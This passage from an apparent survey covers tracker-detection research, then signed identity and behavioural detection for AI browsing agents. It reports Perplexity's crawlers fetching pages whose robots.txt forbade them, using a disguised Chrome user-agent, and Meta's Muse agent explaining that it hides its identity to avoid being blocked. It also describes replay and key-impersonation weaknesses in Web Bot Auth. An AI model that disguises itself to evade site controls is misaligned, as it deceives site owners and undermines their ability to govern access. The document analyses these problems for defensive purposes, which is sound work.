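Chen and colleagues did not report a similar test of structure, which would have been a more demanding comparison. They sorted all 3,589 scripts by the structure they shared with blocked ones, so a search for matching syntax trees should have found the moved, inlined and bundled scripts without recording any behaviour. The search would have done worse on scripts that only had some common code with blocked ones, because many unrelated scripts include popular libraries such as jQuery. A shared behaviour signature helps to rule out such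 coincidences.

Behavioural signatures should have their clearest advantage when someone rewrites or encrypts a script thoroughly enough to change its structure but not its actions. But Chen and colleagues' classification has no category for such scripts, so the survey contains no clear example of one.

### Blocking while the page runs

A researcher can wait until a turn has finished before comparing its signature with the known ones, but a content blocker has to act earlier. Chen points out in the 2021 dissertation *Privacy Implications of Emerging Web Technologies* that the privacy harm has already happened by the time the browser has a complete signature.

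Code that has only moved needs just a new filter rule, but inlined and bundled code needs a response in the browser itself.

If a turn only writes to storage, the browser can hold back the changes until the turn ends. Chen proposes sending them to a shadow copy of the storage. When the turn ends, the browser compares the turn's signature with its collection. If there is a match, it discards the changes. Otherwise, it copies them to the real storage. Safari already did something similar while deciding whether a site was tracking a visitor through redirects.

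Network requests are harder, because a browser can't undo one. If a script sends its request halfway through a turn, the blocker has only the first half of the actions to go on. Chen and colleagues estimated that a live blocker would on average have half as much information and would therefore fail to protect the user in 50% of these cases. This is a rough guess, because a tracker that gathers its data first and sends it at the end would give the blocker almost the whole signature, while one that sends a request immediately would give it almost nothing.

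Exact hashes make early decisions harder because the hash of half a list doesn't resemble the hash of the whole. The browser would need additional hashes for the points at which known trackers send their requests. Half of a 13-action signature would also have only six or seven actions, well below the size at which the expert stopped finding false matches.

A browser could in principle hold an image request until the end of the turn, since the script can't see the response before then. The blocker would then have the full signature, but the request would be slightly delayed. The paper doesn't discuss this option, and it wouldn't work for the older kind of request that makes a script wait for an answer.

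Chen and colleagues did not build any of these defences for the study, though they said they were working with a browser maker to do so. They also left open how often blocking a single turn would break a site. A page might fail, for instance, if it relied on data that the browser had just discarded. The recording can also slow the browser. Brave later included PageGraph in its ordinary browser but left it off by default, and it limits the recording of built-in JavaScript functions to its experimental nightly builds to avoid slowing the versions that most people use.

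## How far behavioural detection reached everyday content blockers

Most everyday content blockers still rely mainly on filter lists. The signature study's findings reached their users only as new address rules, and its live blocker remained a proposal. Since 2018, other researchers have built classifiers that recognise trackers partly or wholly by how they behave on a page, and these do well in tests.

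### What current blockers use

In 2024, Amjad and colleagues described uBlock Origin and Brave as relying primarily on manually maintained lists. *SoK*, the 2025 survey of web tracking, reports that Firefox, Edge and Brave use EasyList, EasyPrivacy and a list from the company Disconnect, even to block scripts that collect browser fingerprints. Such scripts would be natural targets for behavioural detection because they have to read many of the machine's properties.

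uBlock Origin and Brave can also swap a tracker's code for a harmless replacement. People write these replacements by hand too, and Amjad and colleagues counted only 27 scripts that the two tools could treat this way.

Safari and Privacy Badger, which use observed behaviour to label domains, are partial exceptions. According to *AdGraph* (2018), a paper by Umar Iqbal and colleagues about a blocker of the same name, Safari looked for third parties that used stored data without user interaction, and Privacy Badger looked for third parties that tracked people on three or more sites.

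Some browsers reduce the need to recognise trackers. Tor Browser reports the same values to every site for many of the properties that make up a fingerprint, so a fingerprinting script collects little identifying information, whoever wrote it. This works like a conduct rule and needs no list or classifier.

### Classifying requests from the whole page

Iqbal and colleagues designed AdGraph to run inside the browser and classify each request before the browser sent it. They modified Chromium to record each page as a graph. PageGraph, the tool used in the signature study, later extended this design.

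AdGraph calculates 64 features for each request. Some describe the request's place in the graph, such as how many scripts have modified the element that triggered it. Others describe the request alone, such as how long its address is, whether the address contains words like "banner", and whether it leads to a third party. A hundred decision trees, each a series of tests learned from a different sample of examples, then vote on whether to block the request.

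The researchers crawled the 10,000 most popular sites and used eight filter lists to label the 540,341 addresses they collected. AdGraph's classifications matched the lists in 95.33% of cases, but a tool that never blocked anything would have matched them in 81%, because the lists blocked only 19% of the addresses.

Some of the mismatches were errors in the lists. The researchers read 100 scripts that AdGraph had flagged and the lists had allowed. They judged 11 to be advertising or tracking, 22 to combine advertising or tracking with useful functions, and 63 to be harmless. They could not decide about the other four. AdGraph did better on images, where 132 of 282 such cases were advertising or tracking. It could therefore find advertising and tracking that list maintainers had missed, but someone would have had to check its suggestions.

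AdGraph also seemed practical to run. Two people tried it on 110 sites and noticed problems on 15.0% of them, compared with 11.4% for Adblock Plus using the same eight lists, a difference of four sites. Serious problems were about equally common with both. AdGraph loaded pages faster than Adblock Plus on 78% of sites. It was also faster than unmodified Chromium on 42%, because the downloads it avoided could save more time than its recording took.

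### How changing an address misled AdGraph

AdGraph's weakness was that it had learned to rely heavily on addresses. In *WebGraph*, Siby, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) rebuilt it and simulated trackers that randomly changed their domain names and the parameters in their addresses. This got 8.72% of the altered requests past the classifier. When the simulated trackers could also use a subdomain of the site the user was visiting, as in CNAME cloaking, the figure rose to 96.62%.

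The classifier's three most informative features were the length of the address, whether its domain was a subdomain of the site, and whether it belonged to a third party. A tracker could change all three with a little help from the site, without changing what it did.

Siby and colleagues' remedy, WebGraph, discards the features that describe a request in isolation and adds features that describe how information moves. A browser normally keeps each company's cookies separate, so two trackers must exchange identifiers through the page to combine their records. For example, the first tracker's script can read its own identifier, "userA", from a cookie and put it in the address of a request to the second tracker. The browser attaches the second tracker's cookie, which contains "user1", so the second tracker can link the two identifiers to the same person. WebGraph looks for stored values that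 reappear in requests, chains of redirects, and unusually heavy use of storage.

The attack that had worked 96.62% of the time worked only 8.34% of the time against WebGraph. But ignoring addresses also lowered WebGraph's precision from 92.2% to 80.6%, so about one in five of the requests it flagged was harmless according to the lists.

Siby and colleagues simulated a more determined attacker, which did better. This tracker could test its changes against the classifier as often as it liked, add elements to the page and reroute its requests. On 100 pages of small or moderate size, it disguised about half of its requests on average. The changes sometimes made harmless parts of the page look like trackers, and the attack succeeded completely without this side effect on only 13 pages.

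The researchers considered this attacker unrealistic, partly because it needed many attempts. That may be right for a classifier that stays on a researcher's server, but if a browser included the classifier, any tracking company could download a copy and experiment on it.

### Reading a script's bytecode

Ghasemisharif and Polakis (2023), in *Read Between the Lines*, ignored addresses from the start. Before Chromium runs a script, its JavaScript engine translates only the functions that the page calls into bytecode, a sequence of simple instructions such as loading a value or jumping to another point. The researchers modified the engine to record which script each sequence came from, then treated the bytecode as text, with instructions as words and functions as sentences.

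They collected 913,890 scripts from the 50,000 most popular sites and removed those with duplicate bytecode, which left 396,370. Their most accurate model used fastText, an existing text classifier, and matched the filter lists on 97.08% of the scripts held back for testing. Renaming a variable or moving the script doesn't change the bytecode. Unlike an exact signature, this kind of classifier can also recognise a script after a harmless line is added.

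The same file can produce different bytecode on different sites, depending on which of its functions each site calls. This gives the method an advantage over anything that examines only the file or its address. But it classifies each script as a whole, so if a site has bundled a tracker with code the site needs, the classifier can't separate them.

Bytecode is also specific to one browser. Firefox's engine uses different instructions, and a new version of Chromium may add some that were not in the model's training data. Ghasemisharif and Polakis would then have to collect new data and retrain the model. Training took 60 hours for fastText. A random forest, the type of model AdGraph uses, trained in under two minutes and raised fewer false alarms, but missed about twice as many trackers.

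### Disabling single functions

Amjad and colleagues tried to solve the bundling problem with NoT.js, which classifies each function in a script separately. The function that sends a request often isn't the one responsible for it. Suppose one part of a page uses a script's `sendRequest` function to fetch pictures, and another part uses it to send a visitor's details to a tracker. Disabling `sendRequest` would stop the tracking but also remove the pictures.

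NoT.js therefore records the call stack, the chain of functions that led to each action. It treats `sendRequest` as two separate items, depending on which function called it, and a classifier labels each one. The system then writes a replacement script in which the tracking call does nothing and the rest of the code stays the same. In principle, this could disable Microsoft's tracker in the Lindex file while leaving the page-building libraries unchanged.

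The researchers generated replacements for half of the 10,000 most popular sites and visited those sites again. The average number of tracking requests per site fell from 28.0 to 8.4, while other requests fell only from 74.3 to 71.5. People also checked 50 pages with particularly difficult scripts and found no damage on 92% of them.

Each replacement fits one script on one site. NoT.js finds the call to disable by line and column number, which fails when the site generates slightly different code on each visit. The replacements for those roughly 5,000 sites took up 9.6 GB, although a user would not need all of them at once.

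The browser decides when to use a replacement by checking the script's address, so a site could presumably avoid the replacement by moving the script. Replacements could not cover calls in inlined scripts, about five per page.

### Labels from the filter lists

All four systems learned from filter lists, and their scores measure how well they reproduce the lists' decisions.

| System | What it judges | Filter lists used as labels | Precision | Recall |
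|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdGraph | Each request | Eight | 89.1% | 86.6% |
| WebGraph, without address features | Each request | The same eight | 80.6% | 90.0% |
| Bytecode classifier, using fastText | Each external script | Three | 95.6% | 95.5% |
| NoT.js | Each function | Two | 94.3% | 98.0% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the systems judge different things and the researchers tested them on different data. Iqbal and colleagues knew that the lists had faults, but pointed out that labelling so much of the web by hand was far more work than a research project could do.

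When a classifier is scored against a filter list that is wrong, its correct verdicts can count as errors. Ghasemisharif and Polakis examined 30 of their random forest's 334 apparent false alarms and found tracking or advertising code in 23 of them, so its true precision was probably higher than reported. In a similar check of NoT.js, however, 40 of 50 apparent false alarms were real mistakes.

The lists also reflect what their maintainers are prepared to block. Ghasemisharif and Polakis labelled a script harmless if the lists made an exception for it, and their models let through more than 90% of the 538 such scripts in the test data. The researchers present this as a success, since blocking those scripts could damage pages. But it means the models had partly learned to predict what a maintainer would block, rather than whether a script tracks people.

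Relying on lists also limits where researchers can test a classifier. Iqbal and colleagues tested AdGraph only on popular sites because lists miss too much on less popular ones. Yet they hoped it could help write lists for regions and languages with few volunteers, where its accuracy is hardest to measure.

A review by Rieder, Raschke and colleagues, *SoK: After Decades of Web Tracker Detection, What's Next?* (2026), covers 59 studies that built tracker detectors. It finds that both simple and complex detectors have scored 80% or higher for years, and suggests that detection no longer seems to be the problem. If so, blockers must still use lists for reasons other than poor detection.

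### Obstacles to everyday use

Some of these methods are too slow to run while a user waits for a page. WebGraph needed about 15 seconds per site just to calculate its features, and Ghasemisharif and Polakis measured 345 seconds per site on their own equipment. AdGraph was fast enough, so its absence from ordinary browsers needs another explanation.

One likely reason is that the full version of AdGraph had to be built into the browser. Iqbal and colleagues also built it as an extension, which anyone could have installed, but an extension can't reliably identify which script caused an event, and recall fell by 16%. Only a browser maker could offer users the full version, and it would then have to maintain the changes through every Chromium update.

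Chromium's developers have accepted less accurate tracing of page changes in exchange for speed. At the time of the AdGraph paper, the browser already included AdTracker, which traces changes to the script responsible so that Chromium can detect ads that break Google's rules, such as ones that cover the page. AdTracker did not cover certain small tasks that run after a script's main work, so a script could avoid being traced by making its changes there.

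Broken pages are another obstacle, and how hard they are to fix may matter more than how often they occur. A filter list can be corrected by editing a single line, but a vote among a hundred decision trees has no such line. Ghasemisharif and Polakis concede that bytecode means too little to a human reader to explain their models' decisions. An engineer could add an exception for the broken site, but that would be another rule based on address.

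Chrome restricts extensions further. Google announced Manifest V3, the current version of its extension framework, in 2018 and introduced it gradually. Under the previous version, an extension could run its own code on each request to decide whether to cancel it. Under Manifest V3, the extension gives Chrome a set of rules in advance, and Chrome applies them. *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025) reports a basic allowance of 30,000 rules per extension and a total of 330,000 across all extensions in a browser.

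Google said that the change would improve security and speed. Some extensions had used their access to steal data, insert advertisements or mine cryptocurrency. Critics suspected that Google, which has a large advertising business, wanted weaker ad blockers. Firefox adopted a version of Manifest V3 meant to preserve what ad blockers could do, according to *Manifest V3 Unveiled* (2024). *Agentic AI* (2026) notes that Chrome users can now avoid the restriction only by switching browsers.

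The change has harmed list-based blocking less than many people feared. *Privacy vs. Profit* compared the old and new versions of Adblock Plus, AdGuard, Stands and uBlock Origin on several samples of 114 to 191 sites. It found no statistically significant loss in blocking ads or trackers, although the new versions more often left empty spaces where ads had been. Siby and colleagues cite a finding that almost 90% of the rules in filter lists are rarely or never used, so the cap on rules may matter little.

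We can learn little about behavioural blocking from that result, because the four extensions weren't attempting it. Manifest V3 restricts the live decisions an extension has to make if it watches a page before choosing what to block, as Chen and colleagues warned in 2020. Under the old system, for example, NoT.js could edit a script as it arrived, but now it has to block the script and redirect the browser to a replacement prepared earlier. But Manifest V3 applies only to extensions, so it can't explain why browser makers didn't build these methods into their own products.

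### Finding trackers by behaviour and blocking them by address

In practice, behavioural detection has mostly been used to find trackers and the addresses by which to block them. Siby and colleagues intended WebGraph for maintaining filter lists, and Ghasemisharif and Polakis intended their bytecode classifier for the same purpose. They reported the trackers they had confirmed by hand to EasyList, which had accepted one by the time they published. Although AdGraph could block by itself, it was also proposed as a way to find missing and outdated rules.

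The 2026 studies of first-party tracking by Jazlan and colleagues and by Böttger and colleagues also ended in new address rules.

This arrangement avoids several obstacles. A researcher can run a slow, heavily modified browser once and share the result with millions of people as a short line of text, which a maintainer can check before anyone uses it. It also helps with the main weakness of lists, their delay in covering newly discovered trackers, which can be as long as three months. Siby and colleagues estimated that WebGraph could process 10,000 sites in about 17 hours on seven machines, which would allow daily updates.

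Better detection helps only when a tracker has an address that a list can safely block, so it does little against bundled and inlined trackers.

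## Declared and signed identity for AI agents

A tracking company gains nothing by helping a filter list recognise its scripts, but the company behind an AI agent may well gain from being recognised, because a website that knows the agent can choose to let it in. Much of the work on identifying agents therefore tries to make provenance labels harder to forge, so that honest operators can prove who they are. This work is much less useful for identifying operators who don't want to be recognised.

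### Names and robots.txt

The user-agent string is the weakest label. As Pritchett points out in *How to check whether a GPTBot hit is really from OpenAI* (2026), any script can call itself "GPTBot", the name of OpenAI's crawler.

The format lets an agent name both itself and Chrome. Naming Chrome gets sites to send the agent a page that displays properly. In 2025 Cloudflare said that agents often use the plain Chrome string because they have no clear way to declare themselves as partly automated browsers.

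A site can address crawlers by name in robots.txt, a text file at a fixed location that lists which parts of the site each crawler should avoid. For example, a site can use the line `User-Agent: Cloudflare-AgentReadiness` followed by `Disallow: /` to request that one of Cloudflare's scanners stay off the whole site. The file doesn't verify a crawler's identity or block its access, so the crawler's operator decides whether to comply.

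Because the rules identify crawlers by name, site owners have had to write separate ones for each company's crawlers. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, dated October 30, 2026, OpenAI promised to honour a shared robots.txt signal that lets a site state its AI training preferences once for all participating companies. The signal is closer to a conduct rule than a label, since it concerns what happens to the content, regardless of who collects it. Compliance is voluntary, and the signal doesn't cover an agent that visits a shop on a customer's behalf.

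### Network addresses

A visitor's network address is harder to fake, because the site's reply has to reach it. OpenAI publishes the addresses that GPTBot uses, so a site owner can check the logged address of a suspicious visit against that list. Pritchett counts the visit as verified if the address is on the list and as "claimed, not fake" if it isn't. The second label is sensible because a site's copy of the list may be out of date.

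Some operators also support reverse lookup. The site looks up the address in the domain name system to find its name, and checks that the name is in the operator's domain. Whoever controls an address can attach any name to it, so the site can guard against a false name by looking up that name and checking that it leads back to the same address.

These checks worked reasonably well for crawlers that ran on a company's own machines, but they suit agents less. Many agents run on rented cloud computers, whose addresses pass from one customer to another. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), Meunier and Major describe how a cloud company publishes its address ranges and an agent's operator then republishes some of them, with little to connect those addresses to the operator renting the machines. Buying dedicated addresses is expensive, and they may come with a bad reputation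 from a previous owner.

Eugenio Panero, an engineer at OpenAI, made a similar complaint at a standards meeting in 2025, calling address lists "brittle and clunky" in the slides for *OpenAI Use Case*. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent that July, DataDome, a company that sells bot detection, found that the agent's requests did not come from identifiable addresses and had no verifiable reverse lookup, unlike requests from OpenAI's crawlers.

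### Registries of known bots

Few site owners want to make these checks themselves. Cloudflare relays traffic for many sites, so it can check a visitor once for all of them. It keeps a public directory of "verified bots" whose operators have applied and passed its review. A site owner can admit or block a listed bot with a single rule.

In August 2025 Cloudflare added a category for "signed agents", which Lee introduced in *The age of agents*. A verified bot works for the company that runs it, while a signed agent generally takes instructions from the company's users. Cloudflare's Browser Rendering is a signed agent because customers can use it to run a browser in Cloudflare's cloud for whatever purpose they choose. URL Scanner uses the same browsers, but it is a verified bot because Cloudflare directs what they do and gives them their own signature.

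A registry still needs a reliable way to decide which requests belong to which entry. For signed agents, Cloudflare relies on Web Bot Auth.

### A signed request, step by step

The operator of a signing agent has a pair of keys. The operator signs with the private key and keeps it secret. Anyone can use the public key to check those signatures, but not to make new ones.

Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* shows a real request that OpenAI's agent, then called Operator, sent to a test page in August 2025. The agent added three header fields to the usual ones. `Signature-Agent` named chatgpt.com as the place to find the public key, `Signature` held the signature itself, and `Signature-Input` described how to check it:

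| Part of `Signature-Input` | Value in this request | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Covered parts | The site's domain, the method (POST, which sends data to a site), the path of the page, and the `Signature-Agent` field | Lists what the agent signed |
| `keyid` | A hash of the public key, beginning `otMqcjr1` | Selects the right key |
| `created` | 1754053298, or 13:01:38 UTC on August 1, 2025 | Start of validity |
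| `expires` | 1754056898, exactly one hour later | End of validity |
| `nonce` | A value meant for one use | Lets a site notice a repeated request |
| `tag` | `web-bot-auth` | States the signature's purpose |
| `alg` | `ed25519` | Names the signing method |

To make the signature, the agent writes the covered parts and these settings in a fixed format, then signs the resulting text with its private key.

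The receiving site, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, first checks the tag and the two times. It then fetches the list of public keys over an encrypted connection from a reserved path on chatgpt.com and picks the key whose hash matches `keyid`. Finally, it rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and uses the public key to check the signature. If someone changed the request's path in transit, the rebuilt text differs from the text that was signed, and the check fails. The site keeps the key list for a while to avoid fetching it for every request.

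A site has to record where it found each key. Otherwise, an impostor could publish a key on its own domain and send a signed request so that the site stores the key, then sign a second request with the same key but name chatgpt.com as the source. A site that searched its stored keys by `keyid` alone would find a match and attribute the request to OpenAI without ever checking OpenAI's list. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up the address and the key together.

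### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that a holder of the private key signed the covered parts of the request, and that the domain listed the matching public key when the site fetched the list. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether the agent has permission for what it is doing.

If a ChatGPT user told the agent to post fake reviews on a shop's website, every request could carry a valid signature. The shop would know that it could complain to OpenAI, but not which user had given the instruction. Knowing the company can still be useful. If the false murder tip in Philadelphia had been signed, the police could have known immediately which company's system sent it.

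The site may also know nothing about the domain. Anyone can register one, publish a key there and sign requests correctly. An operator with a bad reputation can switch to a new domain, much as a tracker moves to a new address, and the protocol is not designed to prevent this. Switching gains the operator little at a site that admits only domains it already trusts, but it works as well as it does against a filter list if the site admits everyone except known offenders.

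Most web requests are unsigned, and Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature doesn't show that the sender is automated, human or evasive.

### Replayed requests and stolen keys

Someone who copies a signed request may be able to send it again, which is called a replay. The protocol only requires the signature to cover the site's domain, so the copy won't work on other sites. But if the signature covers nothing else, it remains valid for any page and any action on the original site until it expires.

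OpenAI's request was better protected because its signature also covered the method and the path. But it didn't cover the body, which holds the data in a POST request. Someone with a copy of the request could have sent different data to the same page for up to an hour, unless the site kept track of nonces. An operator can prevent this by adding a hash of the body to the request and signing the hash. Meunier and Major decided not to require this, because most automated requests only fetch pages and have no body.

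Encryption makes it difficult for outsiders to copy a signature, so the greater risk is probably an intermediary or someone with access to a server's logs. Short validity periods also help. Meunier and Major recommend no more than 24 hours, while Rijo reports in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026) that Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check for repeated nonces.

A stolen private key is more serious, because the thief can sign any number of new requests in the operator's name. The protocol has no way to revoke a key, so the operator can only remove it from the published list and wait for each site to fetch the list again. The draft's example lets sites keep a list for a day, during which the stolen key would still work. Meunier and Major suggest that short-lived signatures act faster, but these only limit how long a copied signature can be used and wouldn't stop a thief who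 can make new ones.

### Who signs and who checks

Web Bot Auth is still a draft. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in February 2024. In May 2025, Cloudflare proposed using that standard for bots, and the IETF approved a working group that October. According to Rijo, the group adopted the protocol on September 1, 2026, after it had been in use for more than a year. The September draft, by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, expires on March 5, 2027, unless a newer version replaces it.

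OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* states that ChatGPT Work's cloud browser, which carries out tasks from OpenAI's cloud, signs its outgoing requests. Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel, which provide hosting or security for websites, check the signatures automatically. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, also signs its browser traffic. Cloudflare's first group of signed agents included Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

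Google signs only some of its agent's requests, according to *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, and advises sites to keep checking IP addresses, reverse DNS lookups and user-agent strings as well. A site that accepted only signed requests would therefore block some genuine Google traffic. Where speed matters, Google suggests that sites send the page first and check the signature afterwards, applying any penalty to the caller's later requests.

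Personal agents, which carry out errands for individual customers, have been slower to identify themselves. Meta released one called Muse to adults in the United States on September 8, 2026. Kevin Gosschalk of Arkose Labs, which sells bot detection, had Muse log in to his United Airlines account through a browser and book a flight, although United had built nothing for agents to use. Gosschalk reports in *Population Two Arrives* that neither Muse nor Instinct, a competing agent, identified itself to the sites it used.

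When Gosschalk asked Muse why it did not identify itself, it replied that no standard existed, that it was doing nothing malicious, and that sites would block it if it disclosed what it was. He noted that a model's explanation of itself is not evidence of its makers' reasons. The last answer does describe a real incentive, however. Gosschalk argued that no agent that is meant to work will identify itself if sites block it for doing so. He predicted that Meta would identify Muse at the checkout, where recognition helps a sale go through, but not at the login page.

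Meta began signing some of Muse's requests about a month later. Rijo reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (2026) that DataDome first saw the signatures around October 12, that Meta had announced nothing, and that few requests carried them by the end of the month. Meta may be disclosing selectively, as Gosschalk predicted, or starting a gradual rollout. Either way, a site can't treat a missing signature as evidence that a request didn't come from Muse.

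OpenAI's instructions for recognising signed traffic cover ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser but don't mention Dots, the company's personal agent, so a site can't infer from them that Dots signs its requests.

Signed identity would be harder to apply to Instinct than to Muse, which runs on machines in Meta's cloud, where Meta can keep a private key. Instinct operates a phone or computer as a person would, and Gosschalk thought its traffic came from home connections. To recognise agents like this without their cooperation, a site has to rely on other evidence, such as how they type and scroll.

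### Telling apart the people behind one agent

Even if Muse's signatures were perfect, a shop that blocked Muse because one customer used it to abuse discounts would also lose every honest customer who uses Muse.

Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (November 5, 2026) describes this loss of contact with the user as a general problem with agents that run in the cloud. According to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026), the company's interim solution is a Hashed User ID, which a site can use to act against one account without affecting the agent's other users.

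Cloudflare, rather than the agent's operator, creates this identifier by hashing the username that someone enters on a site, as Lee explains in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection*. The same username produces a different code on another site, and Cloudflare doesn't store the username. The shop can therefore block the discount abuser's code, whether the next login comes from Muse, another agent or the customer directly.

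The identifier represents an account rather than a person, so if a thief logs in with a stolen password, the identifier is still the victim's. A blocked customer can also open a new account, although Lee argues that repeatedly creating believable accounts is more trouble for an abuser than changing addresses.

Cloudflare can show which assistant was acting for an account, but only during logins and sign-ups, according to its *Changelog*. This doesn't help with visitors who never log in, such as an agent reading a newspaper for its user. Assistants that Cloudflare doesn't recognise appear as ordinary traffic.

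Cloudflare also announced a coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, to develop open standards for agents to prove whom they work for, but didn't name its members. Web Bot Auth omits such proof by design. Meunier and Major advise against giving an individual a signing key, because every site that person's agent visited could use the key to track them.

### Perplexity's undeclared crawling

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of disguising some of its crawling. Cloudflare had set up new websites that no search engine had indexed, with robots.txt files that disallowed all crawlers. When its staff asked Perplexity about these sites, the answers included details from their pages. Cloudflare also reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, further requests arrived under an ordinary Chrome user-agent string, from IP addresses Perplexity did not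 list as its own. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

Perplexity replied that its system fetched pages because users had asked about them, and that rules for crawlers should not restrict an assistant doing this. It also accused Cloudflare of confusing its traffic with that of Browserbase, a company that rents cloud browsers to many customers. Perplexity said it used Browserbase only occasionally.

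The test sites are good evidence that Perplexity obtained pages whose owner had asked automated visitors to stay away, and Perplexity's first argument is more a defence of the practice than a denial. An outsider would find it much harder to judge how much of the disguised traffic came from Perplexity, because the requests had no reliable label.

Signatures would have settled only part of this. Browserbase joined Cloudflare's signed agents later that month, and its signatures can distinguish its browsers from Perplexity's own servers. But a Browserbase signature alone doesn't identify the customer behind a request.

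### Amazon's lawsuit over Comet

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity concerned the Assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, an agent that can find and buy products for people in their own accounts. According to the court, the Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate Amazon's site (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026).

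Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use Amazon's store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law.

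On March 9, 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. It reasoned that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission and that the account holders' permission was not enough. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit appeals court put the order on hold before it took effect.

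On appeal, Perplexity accused Amazon of protecting its own AI tools and wanting to "bombard" shoppers with advertisements (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026). Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of both laws (Konnath, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*, 2026).

On August 4 the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction. The central point, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), is the court's view that users, not Perplexity itself, "access" Amazon's computers through the Assistant. The judges also found that an injunction would harm consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

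Amazon asked the full court to reconsider the August ruling against it. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on September 10.

The ruling decided only whether Amazon could have an injunction, not the whole lawsuit. Retail Insight Network notes that the judges limited it to the facts before them and set no general rules for AI agents. Comet, for example, runs on the user's own computer, so a court might reason differently about an agent such as Muse, which uses a browser in its maker's cloud.

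For now, though, Amazon has not been able to use this law to keep an undeclared agent out. A site in its position has to recognise an agent before it can block it, and Perplexity had a clear reason not to declare its agent. Cloudflare's recent defaults may give other operators more reason not to declare theirs. Since September 15, 2026, sites that join Cloudflare block recognised agents by default on pages with advertisements, and an agent that Cloudflare does not recognise can avoid the block.

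### Who decides which agents to trust

Those defaults also show how much influence Cloudflare has. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports signed requests but objects to how Cloudflare turns them into permission. To enter Cloudflare's directory, an operator has to apply, accept the company's policies and send enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes inactive entries. A small developer could sign every request correctly and still not qualify. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in identifying crawlers, because it has been testing a service that charges them for access and needs to know who they are to do so.

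The main reply is that the protocol doesn't depend on Cloudflare. Any operator can publish a key on its own domain, and any site can fetch the key and check a signature without joining a programme or asking permission. Several of Cloudflare's competitors already do so. Another draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes an open format in which operators can publish an agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys, which would make it easier for others to compile registries.

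This answers the worry that one company could control who can prove an identity, but it doesn't fully settle who decides which proven identities to trust. Meunier and Major leave that decision to each site, but a small site's owner is unlikely to investigate thousands of unfamiliar domains and will probably accept whatever the hosting or security company recommends. Filter lists concentrate influence in a similar way, but their users can switch lists. A developer whose agent Cloudflare rejects has to persuade each site to make an exception.

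## Recognising AI browsing agents by how they type, scroll and click

A script on a web page can record how an AI agent types, scrolls and clicks, even if the agent doesn't declare itself. In 2026 several research teams built test websites to find out how well these recordings could identify agents. Their classifiers recognised agents almost perfectly, as long as the training data included the same agents and tasks.

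### How an agent operates a browser

A browsing agent works in a loop. The software around the language model, called the harness, sends the model a description of the current page. The model outputs an action, such as clicking a button. The harness carries out the action in the browser and sends a description of the changed page back to the model.

Some agents read a page's structure, which the browser stores as a tree of headings, links, buttons and text. Others work from screenshots, and some use both. The choice affects how an agent behaves on the page. Kang and colleagues explain that an agent that relies on screenshots may have to scroll to find a button further down, while one that reads the structure may detect it from the start.

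Most harnesses act through an automation library such as Playwright, or send commands directly through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, an interface for controlling Chrome from another program. This leaves traces in the pointer data. When a person moves the pointer to a button, the browser reports a stream of positions to the page. A program can have the browser click the button immediately, without producing that stream.

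In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested whether such traces come from the library or from the model's reasoning. They recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright, and compared them with simulated bots and recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles sites use to keep bots out. They expected agents to pause while the model was thinking and then act in a burst, so they designed several features to measure this rhythm.

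Those features turned out to be unnecessary. A classifier that used only the rate of pointer movements and the variation in click duration caught every agent session, even when the agent replayed recorded human pointer paths. Choudhary and colleagues concluded that they were detecting the automation library rather than the model's reasoning.

If so, an ordinary Playwright script with no AI should look much the same. The study didn't test this, because its bot data was drawn from statistical distributions, not recorded from real scripts. A site might therefore learn from such a classifier that a visitor is automated, but not that it is an AI agent.

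### Seven agents and 56 students

Wang and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments on identifying agent products. They tested five commercial agents (OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, and Manus) and two open-source ones (Browser Use and Skyvern). Each agent made about 1,000 visits to the team's own website. Every visitor received a separate copy of the site at a random address, so the researchers knew which visitor had produced each recording.

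On each visit, the agent had one of three tasks: book a flight through a form with several pages, search a shop for keyboards under $50 and put three in the cart, or read a forum thread and post a summary as a reply. The researchers also recruited 56 undergraduates, who performed the same tasks on their own computers and contributed 546 recordings.

The team trained classifiers on 80% of the recordings and tested them on the rest. With the students included, a classifier using only browser features had an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.999 for one using only behavioural features and 1.0 for one using both.

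Typing provided some of the most useful features:

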